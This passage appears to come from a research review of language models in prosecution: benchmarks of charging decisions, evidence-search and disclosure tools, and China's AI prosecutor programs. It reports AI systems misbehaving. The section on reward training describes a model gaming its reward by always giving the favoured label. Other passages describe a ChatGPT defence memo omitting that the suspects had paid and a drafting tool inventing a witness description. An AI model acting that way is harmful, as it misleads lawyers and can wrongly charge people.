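Lu and colleagues built their test from prosecutors' decisions, which include the cases that courts never see. PDP-Bench, short for prosecution decision prediction benchmark, contains 4,630 Chinese decisions from January 2014 to March 2026. They cover 190 charges and every provincial-level region of mainland China. The model receives information about the suspect, the procedure so far, and the facts with a list of the evidence. It has to choose one of four outcomes:

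- **Prosecution.** The facts are clear, the evidence is sufficient and the suspect should face trial.
- **Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence.** The evidence still falls short after further investigation.
- **Statutory non-prosecution.** The conduct is not a crime, or the law rules out liability, for instance because of self-defence or an expired time limit.
- **Discretionary non-prosecution.** The suspect committed a crime, but the circumstances are minor and punishment is unnecessary.

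The bag case could end in any of these ways. If nobody could identify the man, the evidence would be insufficient. If he had no weapon in the legal sense and his province had set the threshold at 3,000 yuan, the snatch would ordinarily not be a crime. If the threshold were 2,000 yuan and the woman forgave him, the prosecutor could use discretion not to charge him.

The researchers tried to remove text that gave away the answer, such as a prosecutor's remark that the evidence was lawfully collected and sufficient, which would rule out one of the four outcomes. A language model flagged such passages, and two legal experts removed them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because prosecutors, like judges, wrote their accounts of the facts after they had decided. The experts also added details where the facts were too brief to support the recorded outcome. Working case files would be messier,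 so scores would probably be lower in practice.

Seven models were tested between February and April 2026. The table gives their F1 scores in per cent. The second column shows how well the models named charges on a sample of 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, and the last column gives each model's average score across the four outcomes.

| Model | Charges, macro-F1 | Prosecution | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary | Four outcomes, macro-F1 |
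|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 82.4 | 89.5 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 45.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.0 | 87.7 | 66.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 | 92.7 | 72.1 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.6 | 87.0 | 55.8 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 62.5 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 91.2 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 30.1 |

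All seven models did well on prosecution, including GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never identified a case with insufficient evidence. Its micro-F1, which mostly reflects performance on the most common outcome, was 83.7%, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4. An office that looked only at micro-F1 would think the two models were equally good.

The five largest models scored 12 to 18 points lower on the four outcomes than on charges, even though CAIL2018 has about two hundred charges to choose from. CAIL2018 has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen its cases in training, which may explain part of the gap. Models that were better at naming charges also tended to be better at recognising cases that prosecutors had dropped, so the skill carries over to some extent. Even the best models, however, had trouble with the statutory and discretionary outcomes.

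### Rare outcomes and false alarms

A model can score low on a rare outcome even when it finds most of the cases. For example, a model might find 80% of the statutory cases and wrongly apply that label to 2% of all others. In a test of 25 statutory cases and 75 others, it would find 20 and wrongly label one or two others, for an F1 of about 86%. If only 100 cases in 5,000 were statutory, the same model would find 80 and wrongly label 98 others, and its F1 would fall to about 58%.

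Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 for statutory cases also differed between test sets. Lu and colleagues measured 55.6% on the full benchmark and 85.3% on a small set with 25 cases of each outcome. The two sets contain different mixes of cases, so neither score alone measures the model's ability.

It is unclear which mix is more realistic. The researchers kept the proportions they found among published decisions, reasoning that a test should resemble real use. But they acknowledge that Chinese procuratorates publish non-prosecution decisions far less often than prosecutions. Dropped cases therefore probably make up a larger share of prosecutors' caseloads than of PDP-Bench, and a model might raise fewer false alarms in practice for each dropped case it finds.

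Three of Gemini's mistakes show what it overlooked. In one, a livestock official helped his nephew get 100,000 yuan in subsidies for a sheep farm that did not qualify. The official denied intending to take the money and had never held it. One person's statement was the only direct evidence for a related bribery allegation. Gemini treated the official's role in the application as proof of intent, but the procuratorate dropped the case for insufficient evidence.

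The second suspect was a village officer who had falsified 47,550 yuan of compensation payments for coal-bed gas. Gemini classed him as a state official, for whom the threshold for a crime is 30,000 yuan. The procuratorate found that this task did not make him a state official, so the rule for company staff applied. He had committed no crime because the threshold under that rule is 60,000 yuan.

In the third case, a driver caused a fatal accident, then surrendered, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini identified the crime and the surrender but treated the mitigating facts only as reasons for a shorter sentence. The procuratorate decided that those facts made punishment unnecessary.

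Gemini recommended prosecution in all three cases, and a longer list of charges would not have helped much in any of them. The official's case depended on what the evidence did not prove, and the village officer's case depended on a narrow definition. But another prosecutor might reasonably have taken the driver's case to court. A low score on discretionary cases partly measures disagreement with one office's policy, so even a careful model can't be expected to reach 100%.

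### More thinking, legal training and better prompts

Lu and colleagues tried three common ways of improving the results. They tested two of these on the set with 25 cases of each outcome, running every case eight times.

Letting the models reason for longer had mixed effects. Between no extra reasoning and the medium setting, GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 53.6% to 78.1% for statutory cases but fell from 44.8% to 37.8% for discretionary cases. Its macro-F1 fell from 64.0% at the second-highest setting to 41.0% at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at the medium setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best at its lowest setting above zero.

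Improving the prompt helped more. The researchers either added legal definitions of the four outcomes or included a worked example in which the prosecutor had let off a drunk motorcyclist. The definitions raised Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 from 58.1% to 66.2% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 70.6% to 63.6%. The example raised Qwen3.6-Max's macro-F1 from 70.3% to 76.9% and improved the discretionary scores of four of the five models by 6.5 to 12.1 points.

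Extra legal training made some models worse. On the full benchmark, a version of DISC-LawLLM, the model that had acquitted nobody in Zhang and colleagues' test, scored under 10% on each of the three non-prosecution outcomes, compared with 20% to 30% for the general model that Lu and colleagues paired with it. A newer legal model, LegalOne-R1-8B, had a higher macro-F1 than its general counterpart (53.9% against 45.5%) but a lower F1 for prosecution (80.8% against 92.6%), so it did better on the non-prosecution outcomes overall and worse on prosecution.

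The researchers count all three methods as failures under a strict standard that required a method to help every model and every outcome, and also to remove the difficulty with statutory and discretionary cases. An office that had chosen Qwen3.6-Max would care more about the gain from a worked example than about whether the same example helped GPT-5.4. It would still have to test the prompt on its own files, since nobody could have predicted from reading the definitions that they would help Claude and hurt DeepSeek.

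### When a reward teaches the wrong lesson

The fourth attempt used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on separate sets of 2,000 prosecutors' decisions. A correct outcome earned 1 point, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, and an unreadable answer earned nothing. One set contained equal numbers of the four outcomes. In the others, one type of non-prosecution made up 40% or 55%, to give the model more practice with it.

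The model learned to give the favoured answer far too often. The table compares its performance on PDP-Bench before training and after training on sets in which that answer made up 55% of cases.

| Outcome | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 64% | 8% | 24% | 91% | 34% | 14% |
| Discretionary | 37% | 14% | 16% | 95% | 22% | 24% |
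| Statutory | 42% | 10% | 27% | 43% | 33% | 16% |

After training, the model found 91% of the cases with insufficient evidence. But for each one it found, it wrongly flagged more than eleven others, so a prosecutor would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

The way the reward was calculated explains much of this. When 55% of the training cases have insufficient evidence, a model that always gives that answer scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 0.60 points per case, without reading the file. The trained model scored roughly 0.65 to 0.70, so this shortcut was enough to get most of its reward. The shortcut stopped working on PDP-Bench, where prosecutions are much more common. Because the reward depended only on the final label, it did not directly reward checking whether each part of the offence had enough evidence.

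The model failed on statutory cases for a different reason. For each case, the training method has the model write eight answers and strengthens those that earn a higher reward than the others. If all eight make the same mistake, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the case. Before training, the model rarely suggested self-defence, an expired time limit or any other legal bar to prosecution, so raising the share of statutory cases did not help much.

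Using equal numbers of each outcome improved results for two of the three categories. F1 rose from 34% to 45% for insufficient evidence and from 22% to 29% for discretionary cases, but fell from 33% to 20% for statutory ones. Overall macro-F1 barely changed. Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding the steps of the reasoning, such as checking the evidence for each element, as well as the answer. They did not test this, and a small model's failure under one kind of reward does not show how a larger model would respond.

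### Memos from police reports

Official decisions are tidier than the papers a prosecutor sees first. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) obtained real police reports from three American departments and randomly chose 20 about shoplifting, petty theft or drugs. They wrote a second version of each report with a planted legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as small inconsistencies. Four were moderate and cast doubt on some of the evidence, and eight were severe enough to undermine the case, such as the arrest of the wrong person.

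The researchers had planned to look for racial bias, so they also made about 30 copies of each version with different names, half typical of Black men and half of white men. They gave every copy to ChatGPT 30 times under each of four prompts, which produced over 140,000 memos. Two prompts came from a prosecutor and two from a defence lawyer, and each pair had one short prompt and one that described in detail what the memo should cover. ChatGPT also had to score each case from 0 to 100. A score above 50 favours prosecution, and a score below 50 favours dismissal or diversion, which means sending the suspect to a programme such as treatment instead of court.

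The suspect's race changed the score by less than half a point, while the other differences were much larger. The table shows average scores calculated by adding up the effects in the study's main statistical model, which adjusts for differences between the 20 reports.

| Prompt | Original report | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
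| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, detailed | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

Minor and moderate flaws hardly affected the scores. Severe flaws lowered them by 15 to 35 points, and with the detailed prompts the average fell below 50. According to the article's abstract, the model recommends prosecution even when there are clear constitutional violations. That claim is stronger than these averages support, but it fits some of the individual memos. In one report, officers stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found crack cocaine. ChatGPT recommended prosecution because of the seriousness of the offence and did not mention that a court would probably exclude the evidence.

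The defence prompts asked how the prosecutor was likely to proceed, so a high score could be a realistic forecast of a harsh decision rather than a sign that ChatGPT had ignored its role as a defence assistant. One memo is more worrying. It was written for a lawyer defending a shoplifting suspect, but it left out the police report's statement that the suspects had paid for the items.

When a memo mentioned a legal problem, the average score was about 45, but ChatGPT still favoured prosecution in 36% of such cases. The researchers identified these memos by searching for words such as "misidentified" and "unconstitutional", but also "footage" and "accused". A memo that only referred to a shop's camera footage would have counted, so the true share of memos that recognised a flaw but still favoured prosecution could be quite different.

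Average scores of 74 to 88 for the original reports are hard to judge without human prosecutors' decisions on the same 20 cases. Pulvino and colleagues point out that many American prosecutors' offices now divert or dismiss offences this minor. ChatGPT gave an average of 68.5 to a school student caught with a marijuana vape and 70.9 to a person accused of stealing goods worth $13. Whether those scores are too high depends on the local prosecutor's policy, which the prompts did not include.

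The researchers point to the text that language models learn from as a likely cause. Charging documents and police press releases describe events from the authorities' side, and more than 90% of American convictions come from guilty pleas. A case that a prosecutor drops or diverts leaves fewer documents. If this explanation is right, people who were never charged are largely missing from the training data of general language models, much as they are from CAIL2018.

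The most obvious objection to the study is that it used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was well out of date when the article appeared. Pulvino and colleagues reply that newer models will have their own tendencies, which will go unnoticed unless the models are tested on realistic legal work. They add that a model better at detecting signs of race might respond to some that GPT-3.5-Turbo missed. These are good reasons to repeat the experiment, but they are not evidence that a current model leans towards prosecution to the same degree.

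PDP-Bench gives some indication of how later models behave, though in another country and on a different task. Among its seven models, those better at naming charges were more often right when they recommended prosecution, but they also tended to miss more of the cases that prosecutors had taken to court. A prosecutor who switched to a stronger model might therefore see fewer unjustified recommendations to charge and more mistaken suggestions to drop a case.

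## What do evidence-support tools do, and what do they miss?

Software that only finds and organises evidence doesn't recommend charges, so it can't make the mistakes that PDP-Bench measures. It can still mislead a lawyer, mainly by leaving out evidence the lawyer would have wanted to see.

### Searching four hours of footage

In *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, an October 2026 article from the Utah broadcaster KSL, district attorney Sim Gill describes five officers answering a call that lasts 45 minutes. If each officer's camera records separately, prosecutors receive nearly four hours of video. Gill's office uses software that produces searchable transcripts and flags moments that may matter, which a lawyer then watches.

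A speech-recognition program transcribes the sound and records the time of each word. A step called diarisation then assigns the words to speakers, and the lawyer can search the transcript. To search the pictures, a model converts each frame and a description such as "person on a bicycle" into lists of numbers on a common scale, then returns the frames whose numbers are closest to the description's.

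Each step can lose or distort information. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), which examines the risks of language models in policing in England and Wales, warns that transcription tools may misrepresent local dialect or people with communication difficulties. A language model that tidies up the transcript can add more errors.

Suppose the footage contains 20 relevant moments and the tool flags 30 clips, 16 of which are relevant. Its precision is 16/30, or 53%, and its recall is 16/20, or 80%. If each clip lasts two minutes, a lawyer can watch all 30 in an hour, but the 14 irrelevant clips waste about half of it. The four missed moments are a bigger problem because they may be exculpatory, and a lawyer who watches only the flagged clips will never see them.

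The tool may also tend to miss remarks that could help the defendant but don't mention what the lawyer searched for. If the footage came from the bag case and the lawyer searched for "baton" and "weapon", the tool would probably find the officer pulling the baton from under the man's jacket. It might miss the man asking someone to ring his boss because he was due at work at ten, or the woman saying she only wanted her bag back.

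Spot checks are a weak remedy. If the lawyer watches a random tenth of the unflagged footage, each of the four missed moments has roughly a one-in-ten chance of turning up, so the lawyer has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of seeing none of them. Making the tool flag more clips may work better. If it flagged 60 clips and found 19 of the 20 moments, precision would fall to 32% and the viewing time would double, but recall would rise to 95%.

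### How prosecutors and defenders use these tools

Gill's office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions. Staff use it for legal research, in closed systems that keep case information private, but they must read the sources themselves. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, were less careful. CalMatters' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reports that an appeals court has appointed a judge to consider sanctions over the errors in their filings.

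Montgomery County, Texas, uses AI more widely. The KSL article presents the office of its district attorney, Mike Holley, as one where AI already helps in real prosecutions. In *An AI primer for prosecutors on its peril and potential*, Holley (2024) wrote that staff had used AI to summarise arrest reports and jail calls, translate audio, and search a Snapchat spreadsheet of more than 100,000 lines. They had also used it to sort interview statements by whether they pointed towards or away from guilt, and to draft the wording of charges in child pornography cases. Drafting is still support if a prosecutor has already chosen the offence, but the draft has to connect the facts to the legal definition, which is close to making the judgement.

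Defenders have similar tools. Holley describes one at the Los Angeles County Public Defender's Office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. The office's roughly 700 attorneys receive reports from 99 police agencies in many formats, including handwriting. The system recognises which agency sent a report and extracts the useful details. In April 2024 it cost about $4,000 a month, including video transcription, and saved the cost of about 50 administrative jobs.

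Another product, JusticeText, lets public defenders search body-camera footage, interrogations and jail calls. Sonday (2025) reports that it has freed up nearly 50% of its users' time. That figure would be more useful with a recall rate, since a tool can save time by missing relevant evidence. Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reports that both sides in Ventura County, California, use AI warily.

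### Sorting documents for disclosure

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out the stages of disclosure in England and Wales. Investigators keep anything that seems relevant to the case. A disclosure officer lists the relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use, putting sensitive items on a separate list that the defence does not normally receive. The prosecutor then gives the defence the main list and any material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the defence.

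Lawyers in civil cases have used software for this kind of sorting for years. CJTTEC traces the practice in the United States to a 2012 court decision that allowed technology-assisted review. Reviewers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels and scores the rest. In a version called continuous active learning, the program updates its scores as reviewers label more documents. Newer systems run each document through a language model.

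Software can also write the lists. Mondaq's *The future of disclosure* describes two methods that law enforcement agencies are trying out. One uses ordinary software to list each document's metadata, such as its author, date and recipients, and the other uses generative AI to describe the documents. Listing only metadata avoids the risk that AI will invent part of a description, but an entry such as "email, 14 March, two recipients" gives a defence lawyer little idea of whether to ask for the email.

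A tool's mistakes are harder for the defence to catch when they happen early. If the tool wrongly marks a document as irrelevant at the start, the document appears on neither list, and the defence may never learn that it exists. If the document is listed but wrongly marked as unhelpful to the defence, the defence can still see the entry and ask for the document.

Even a good tool can miss many documents in a large case. According to a Home Office announcement of July 2026, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. If one in a thousand would help the defence, a tool with 95% recall would find about 3,800 of them and miss about 200.

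The published British results are mostly about time. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* credits new digital tools with saving 3.4 million hours, a total that includes work other than disclosure. The Home Office expects PoliceAI, a new national centre, to free up 6 million police hours a year by 2028. It also cites an estimate that officers spent 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases in which prosecutors then decided to take no further action. These figures are good reasons to want faster tools, but none measures how often a tool misses exculpatory material.

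The British government plans to pilot AI summaries of digital material and extend them to all police forces in 2027. Peters & Peters' *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the reforms, points out that the reforms officially approve the use of software to identify material without any human review. The government has accepted only in principle that defence lawyers should be able to propose search terms for unused material. Proposing terms would let them look for evidence the prosecution had not thought of, such as the shift roster in the bag case.

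### Matching sentences to the elements of a crime

A tool can also check the file against the legal definition of an offence. It starts with a list of what the prosecution has to prove, looks for sentences relevant to each item, and reports any item without support. Calder and colleagues include a version of this among 15 tasks that police forces could give to language models within five years. The model would read a witness statement and list the "points to prove" that the statement does not cover.

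Evidence is hard to sort when one sentence counts both for and against the accused. In the bag case, "I had the baton with me for work" is both an admission that the man was carrying it and a lawful reason for doing so. A tool that files the sentence only under "carried a weapon" loses the explanation.

A list of missing points can also affect the evidence. An officer who sees that nobody has asked the woman whether the man threatened her may reasonably ring her to ask. But if the officer goes back to her several times until the list is complete, the defence can argue that the police shaped her account. Calder and colleagues raise a similar concern about statements that go through many drafts.

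### Checking a finished judgment

Software can look for mistakes after a court has ruled. In China, prosecutors can review final judgments and ask for a retrial. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, tested whether language models could help with this. Their benchmark contains 8,700 Chinese judgments, each with a single defendant. The researchers altered some of them to contain one of six errors:

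- the wrong one of two similar charges
- a missing charge
- a prison term outside the legal limits
- a prison term that did not properly reflect the sentencing factors
- a fine outside a fixed range
- a fine outside a range that depends on the sum of money in the case

Each model had to decide whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error as concerning the charge, the prison term or the fine, and write a correction. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the 14 models. The last two listed had extra legal training.

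| Model | Detecting an error | Naming its type | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 94.8 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5 | 91.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 50.9 |
| Farui-Plus | 48.1 | 66.4 | 52.7 |
| LawLLM-7B | 26.3 | 39.9 | 31.3 |

The models were good at replacing a wrong charge but had much more trouble with a missing one. A model can use the wrong charge as a starting point for finding the right one, but to detect a missing charge it has to compare all the facts with offences that the judgment doesn't mention. The models also had difficulty with fines, especially those that depended on the amount of money involved.

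Detecting some of the errors may have required little legal knowledge. Qwen3-Max's accuracy was 91.8% when it was given only the facts and the altered ruling, and 97.1% when it was also given the court's original, correct reasoning. It could then detect an error by checking whether the reasoning and the ruling disagreed. When the reasoning contained the error too, as it often would in practice, accuracy was 94.6%. Adding the wrongly cited law articles lowered it to 92.8%.

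Li and colleagues also gave 150 samples to human annotators, who did better than Qwen3-Max at naming the type of error (a macro-F1 of 100% against 92.0%) and at correcting it (70.1% against 53.8%). Both scored low on detecting errors, the humans at 49.5% and the model at 48.5%, but this may be an artefact of the sample. If all 150 judgments contained errors, a nearly perfect checker would score close to 100% for "error" and 0% for "no error", which averages just under 50%. Such a sample also could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when most real judgments are sound.

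A program that reports a conflict between a court's reasoning and its sentence is an evidence-support tool, but it becomes a judgement-making system if it also writes the correct charge. Li and colleagues' results give a practical reason to stop at detection, because every model in the table except the two with legal training was much better at finding errors than at correcting them.

### Similar cases and claims of racial bias

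Defence lawyers can use past cases to argue that prosecutors or courts treated a client unusually harshly. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform founded by Komarla that holds 95,000 California prison records. The platform represents each case as a list of numbers for features such as the severity of the offence and the degree of violence, then looks for cases with similar numbers.

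The platform offers several measures of similarity, and they can disagree. Suppose that a client's case scores 2 for severity and 1 for violence. Case P scores 4 and 2, and case Q scores 2 and 2. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between the numbers:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

This gives 1.00 for P and 0.95 for Q, so P comes first, although it was twice as severe and twice as violent as the client's case. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the points, is 2.24 for P and 1.00 for Q, so Q comes first. A lawyer who reads only the top result would see either P or Q, depending on a software setting.

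California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 has made such comparisons more important. In 1987 the US Supreme Court required defendants to show intentional discrimination in their own case. The Act lets them instead use statistics showing that people of their race in the same county faced more serious charges or longer sentences than others in similar cases. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a full hearing. Two of those claims failed, partly because the courts rejected the experts' methods.

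On Redo.io, the lawyer chooses the cases to compare, and ordinary code does the calculations. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then explains the results in a report. If A of the non-white defendants received a certain sentence and B did not, and C and D are the same counts for white defendants, two of the measures are:

relative risk = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

odds ratio = (A × D) / (B × C)

Suppose 60 of 100 non-white defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants received a longer sentence. The relative risk is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25. Both are correct, but the other side's expert would notice the error if a report called non-white defendants "2.25 times as likely" to receive the longer sentence.

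Komarla had GPT-5-mini write 30 reports. People with university training in statistics gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1, and GPT-5-mini, grading its own reports, gave them 0.71. The reports were weakest on sample size, where the human scores were about 0.6. The model usually stated how many people were in each group but often didn't explain that a small group made the result unreliable. It also didn't consistently explain why two measures might differ.

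The reports got a perfect score for attributing racial disparities to systemic factors rather than criminal tendencies, but the prompt had told the model to do this. That instruction could lead the model to explain a disparity that may not exist. For example, a comparison of Mexican and white people sentenced for property crimes gave an odds ratio of 1.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 4.55. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no disparity.

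The records also leave out misdemeanours (less serious offences), sentences other than prison, and charges that did not lead to a conviction. A lawyer who wants to show that prosecutors let white suspects off more often would need data on the people these records omit. Komarla acknowledges these gaps and recommends that an attorney review every report before filing it. She estimates that the platform does in about an hour, for free, work that would otherwise take weeks or months and cost thousands of dollars. Even a flawed first draft may therefore help a defendant who cannot afford a statistician.

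### Influence without a recommendation

Ranking can influence a charge if the lawyer doesn't have time to review everything. Suppose the footage tool lists its 30 clips by importance, and the prosecutor in the bag case watches only the first ten. If the clips of the baton come first and the man's remarks about his job are at number 25, the prosecutor will see the evidence for robbery and little against it. Calder and colleagues point out that a model may also rank video frames using outdated information about what is important.

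Summaries can influence a charge by what they leave out as well as by their wording. In a recorded call from jail, the man might say, "I needed the baton that night, I was on at ten." The summary "Suspect says he needed the baton that night" is accurate, but it leaves out the half of the sentence that helps him. A prosecutor who reads it may reasonably think he has admitted planning to use a weapon.

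### Volume, and sources that can be checked

The best argument for these tools is that lawyers often can't review all the evidence themselves. *Can AI solve cold cases*, an article in Comstock's, describes a murder trial in Placer County, California, where the evidence included phone location data from two states, drone footage, financial records and more than 100 hours of jail calls. One lawyer would have needed weeks to go through all of this. The prosecutor used a tool called Closure to help organise it and won, though the verdict doesn't prove that the tool worked well.

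A fairer comparison for the footage example is with a lawyer who has only one hour and watches randomly chosen parts of the nearly four hours of video. That lawyer would expect to see about five of the 20 relevant moments, but would see 16 in the same time with the tool. Calder and colleagues similarly argue that when a search would take weeks by hand, finding some of the relevant frames is better than finding none. The case for the tool is much weaker if the lawyer would otherwise have watched all the footage, because the tool then saves less than three hours and misses four relevant moments.

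Lawyers can also check these tools' output more easily than a predicted charge. If a transcript contains a surprising admission, they can click the timestamp beside it to play the recording, but they have no equivalent way to check a prediction such as "Robbery, 71%". These links can help lawyers find false or misleading entries, which improves precision, but they can't reveal moments that the tool never flagged.

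### When software writes the statement

Checking a source is also less useful if a language model wrote it. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, part of an Oxford University survey of AI in justice systems, includes Draft One, the body-camera company Axon's product for drafting police reports from recorded audio. The survey found no systematic or widespread training in using AI tools in the American justice system.

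In England, Hertfordshire police tested a tool called ADA, which drafts witness statements from interviews. Calder and colleagues report that one draft contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described the woman. An invented description could make a weak identification look stronger and lead to a charge. It could also destroy a good case if the witness signed the statement and then contradicted it in court.

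Some errors are harder to spot because the text reads well. A model may remove swear words, even though a suspect's exact words can help prove an offence. It may also give two officers' statements nearly the same wording, which a defence lawyer could present as evidence that the officers had agreed on a story.

Later tools would treat such mistakes as facts. A search for descriptions of the woman would return the invented sentence with a link to a signed statement, and a lawyer who followed the link would find the sentence there. The lawyer would have to check the recording of the interview to learn that the witness never said it.

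An evaluation of the ADA trial compared statements written by officers with statements generated by the tool, but they came from different interviews, so it could not establish which method left out more from the same account. It also found that disclosure officers and prosecutors had unexpected extra work, because police had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement. Those drafts are valuable to the defence because they can show when a detail first appeared and whether an officer removed anything the witness had said.

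## Where has software proposed or issued charges, and how could it be misused?

There is no public record of software charging a real suspect without a human decision. Some Chinese prosecutors have programs that draft indictments, and American companies sell similar products. One research project in Shanghai aimed to have a program choose the charge.

### The Shanghai "AI prosecutor"

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges* (2021) made the project widely known. The Pudong procuratorate in Shanghai, the largest and busiest district prosecution office in China, had built and tested the program. The lead scientist, Shi Yong, directed a big-data laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He and his colleagues wrote in the journal *Management Review* that December that the program could "replace prosecutors in the decision-making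 process to a certain extent".

The program started from a written description of the case. It reduced the text to 1,000 features, most of them too small or abstract to make sense to a person, and used them to choose one of Shanghai's eight most common crimes:

- theft
- fraud
- fraud involving credit cards
- deliberately injuring someone
- dangerous driving
- running a gambling business
- obstructing officials in their work
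- "picking quarrels and provoking trouble"

The list includes neither robbery nor forcible seizure, the two charges a prosecutor would consider in the bag case, so the program could not have output either. Unless it could also output "none of these", it would have had to select another charge, most likely theft.

The reported accuracy was more than 97%, but accounts disagree about what that figure measured. The South China Morning Post reported it as the accuracy of the charges, and said the team had trained the program on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Prosecutor Gets Better at Handling Crime* (2022), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes it as accuracy in judging whether a person is guilty, and says the program was tested on the 17,000 cases. Charge accuracy is the more plausible measure for a program that chooses between offences.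 The difference matters because a model can be good at naming charges but poor at recognising people who should not face one. If the team tested the program on the same cases it had learned from, the figure would also overstate its accuracy on new cases.

Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it was not a breakthrough, because a convolutional network had reached a similar score on CAIL2018 three years earlier with about two hundred possible charges. A 3% error rate would also mean about 500 wrong charges in 17,000 cases.

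The South China Morning Post quoted an unnamed prosecutor in Guangzhou as saying that AI might help detect a mistake but could not replace humans in making a decision. Two months later, Science and Technology Daily attributed almost the same words to Shi. Shi may have backed away from the claim in his own paper, but it seems more likely that the newspaper misattributed the remark. The Guangzhou prosecutor also objected that a program based only on past cases could not predict how the public would react to a charge as society changed.

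*Robo prosecutor*, a report by the German technology site The Decoder, described the program as still in testing. No later public account shows that prosecutors have used it on real suspects or that the team completed its promised upgrades, which would have added rarer crimes and allowed several charges against one suspect.

### System 206 and what followed

Shi's team intended the program to work with System 206, an older tool that many Chinese prosecutors already used to assess evidence. The new program would name the charge, and System 206 would then evaluate the evidence. A prosecutor is supposed to assess the evidence first, because it determines whether there should be a charge at all. A prosecutor who sees "theft" on the screen first can easily end up reading the file for evidence that supports it.

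The Shanghai High People's Court developed System 206 with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, more than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards. One of the system's first functions was to check that a file contained every required piece of evidence. The designers hoped to prevent wrong verdicts based on weak or illegal evidence. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. That claim is too optimistic, because a checklist can show that a witness statement is missing but not whether a statement is true.

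Shi and his colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing tools took no part in filing charges or suggesting sentences. But Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) that System 206 now suggests whether to detain a suspect and predicts the sentence, using more than 50 variables such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Either the system gained these functions after 2021 or Shi and his colleagues understated what it did. In data from Shanghai's procuratorate, cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

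These figures are weak evidence of better recommendations. Prosecutors may have used the system more often in simple cases, which are quicker and less controversial anyway. Judges can consult System 206 too, so a judge and a prosecutor may agree because both have seen the same number.

Shanghai's prosecutors plan to add language models that can read whole case files. A tender, Shanghai Government Procurement's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, sets a deadline of July 2027 and covers twelve common types of crime, again including picking quarrels. The contractor must process more than 20 million pages of past files. The system should point out contradictions in the evidence, suggest follow-up questions while a prosecutor interrogates a suspect, and look for signs of police misconduct, such as interrogation records that are suspiciously alike. The tender does not mention the Pudong program.

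Much of this is evidence support, and the tender requires the system to link its conclusions to the documents behind them. But the system must also draft the prosecutor's review report, which ends with an opinion where a prosecutor would normally propose a charge or recommend dropping the case. Prosecutors will be able to edit the evidence analysis before confirming it. The tender sets a target of at least 90% accuracy for the system's answers, but does not separately limit how often it may wrongly favour prosecution.

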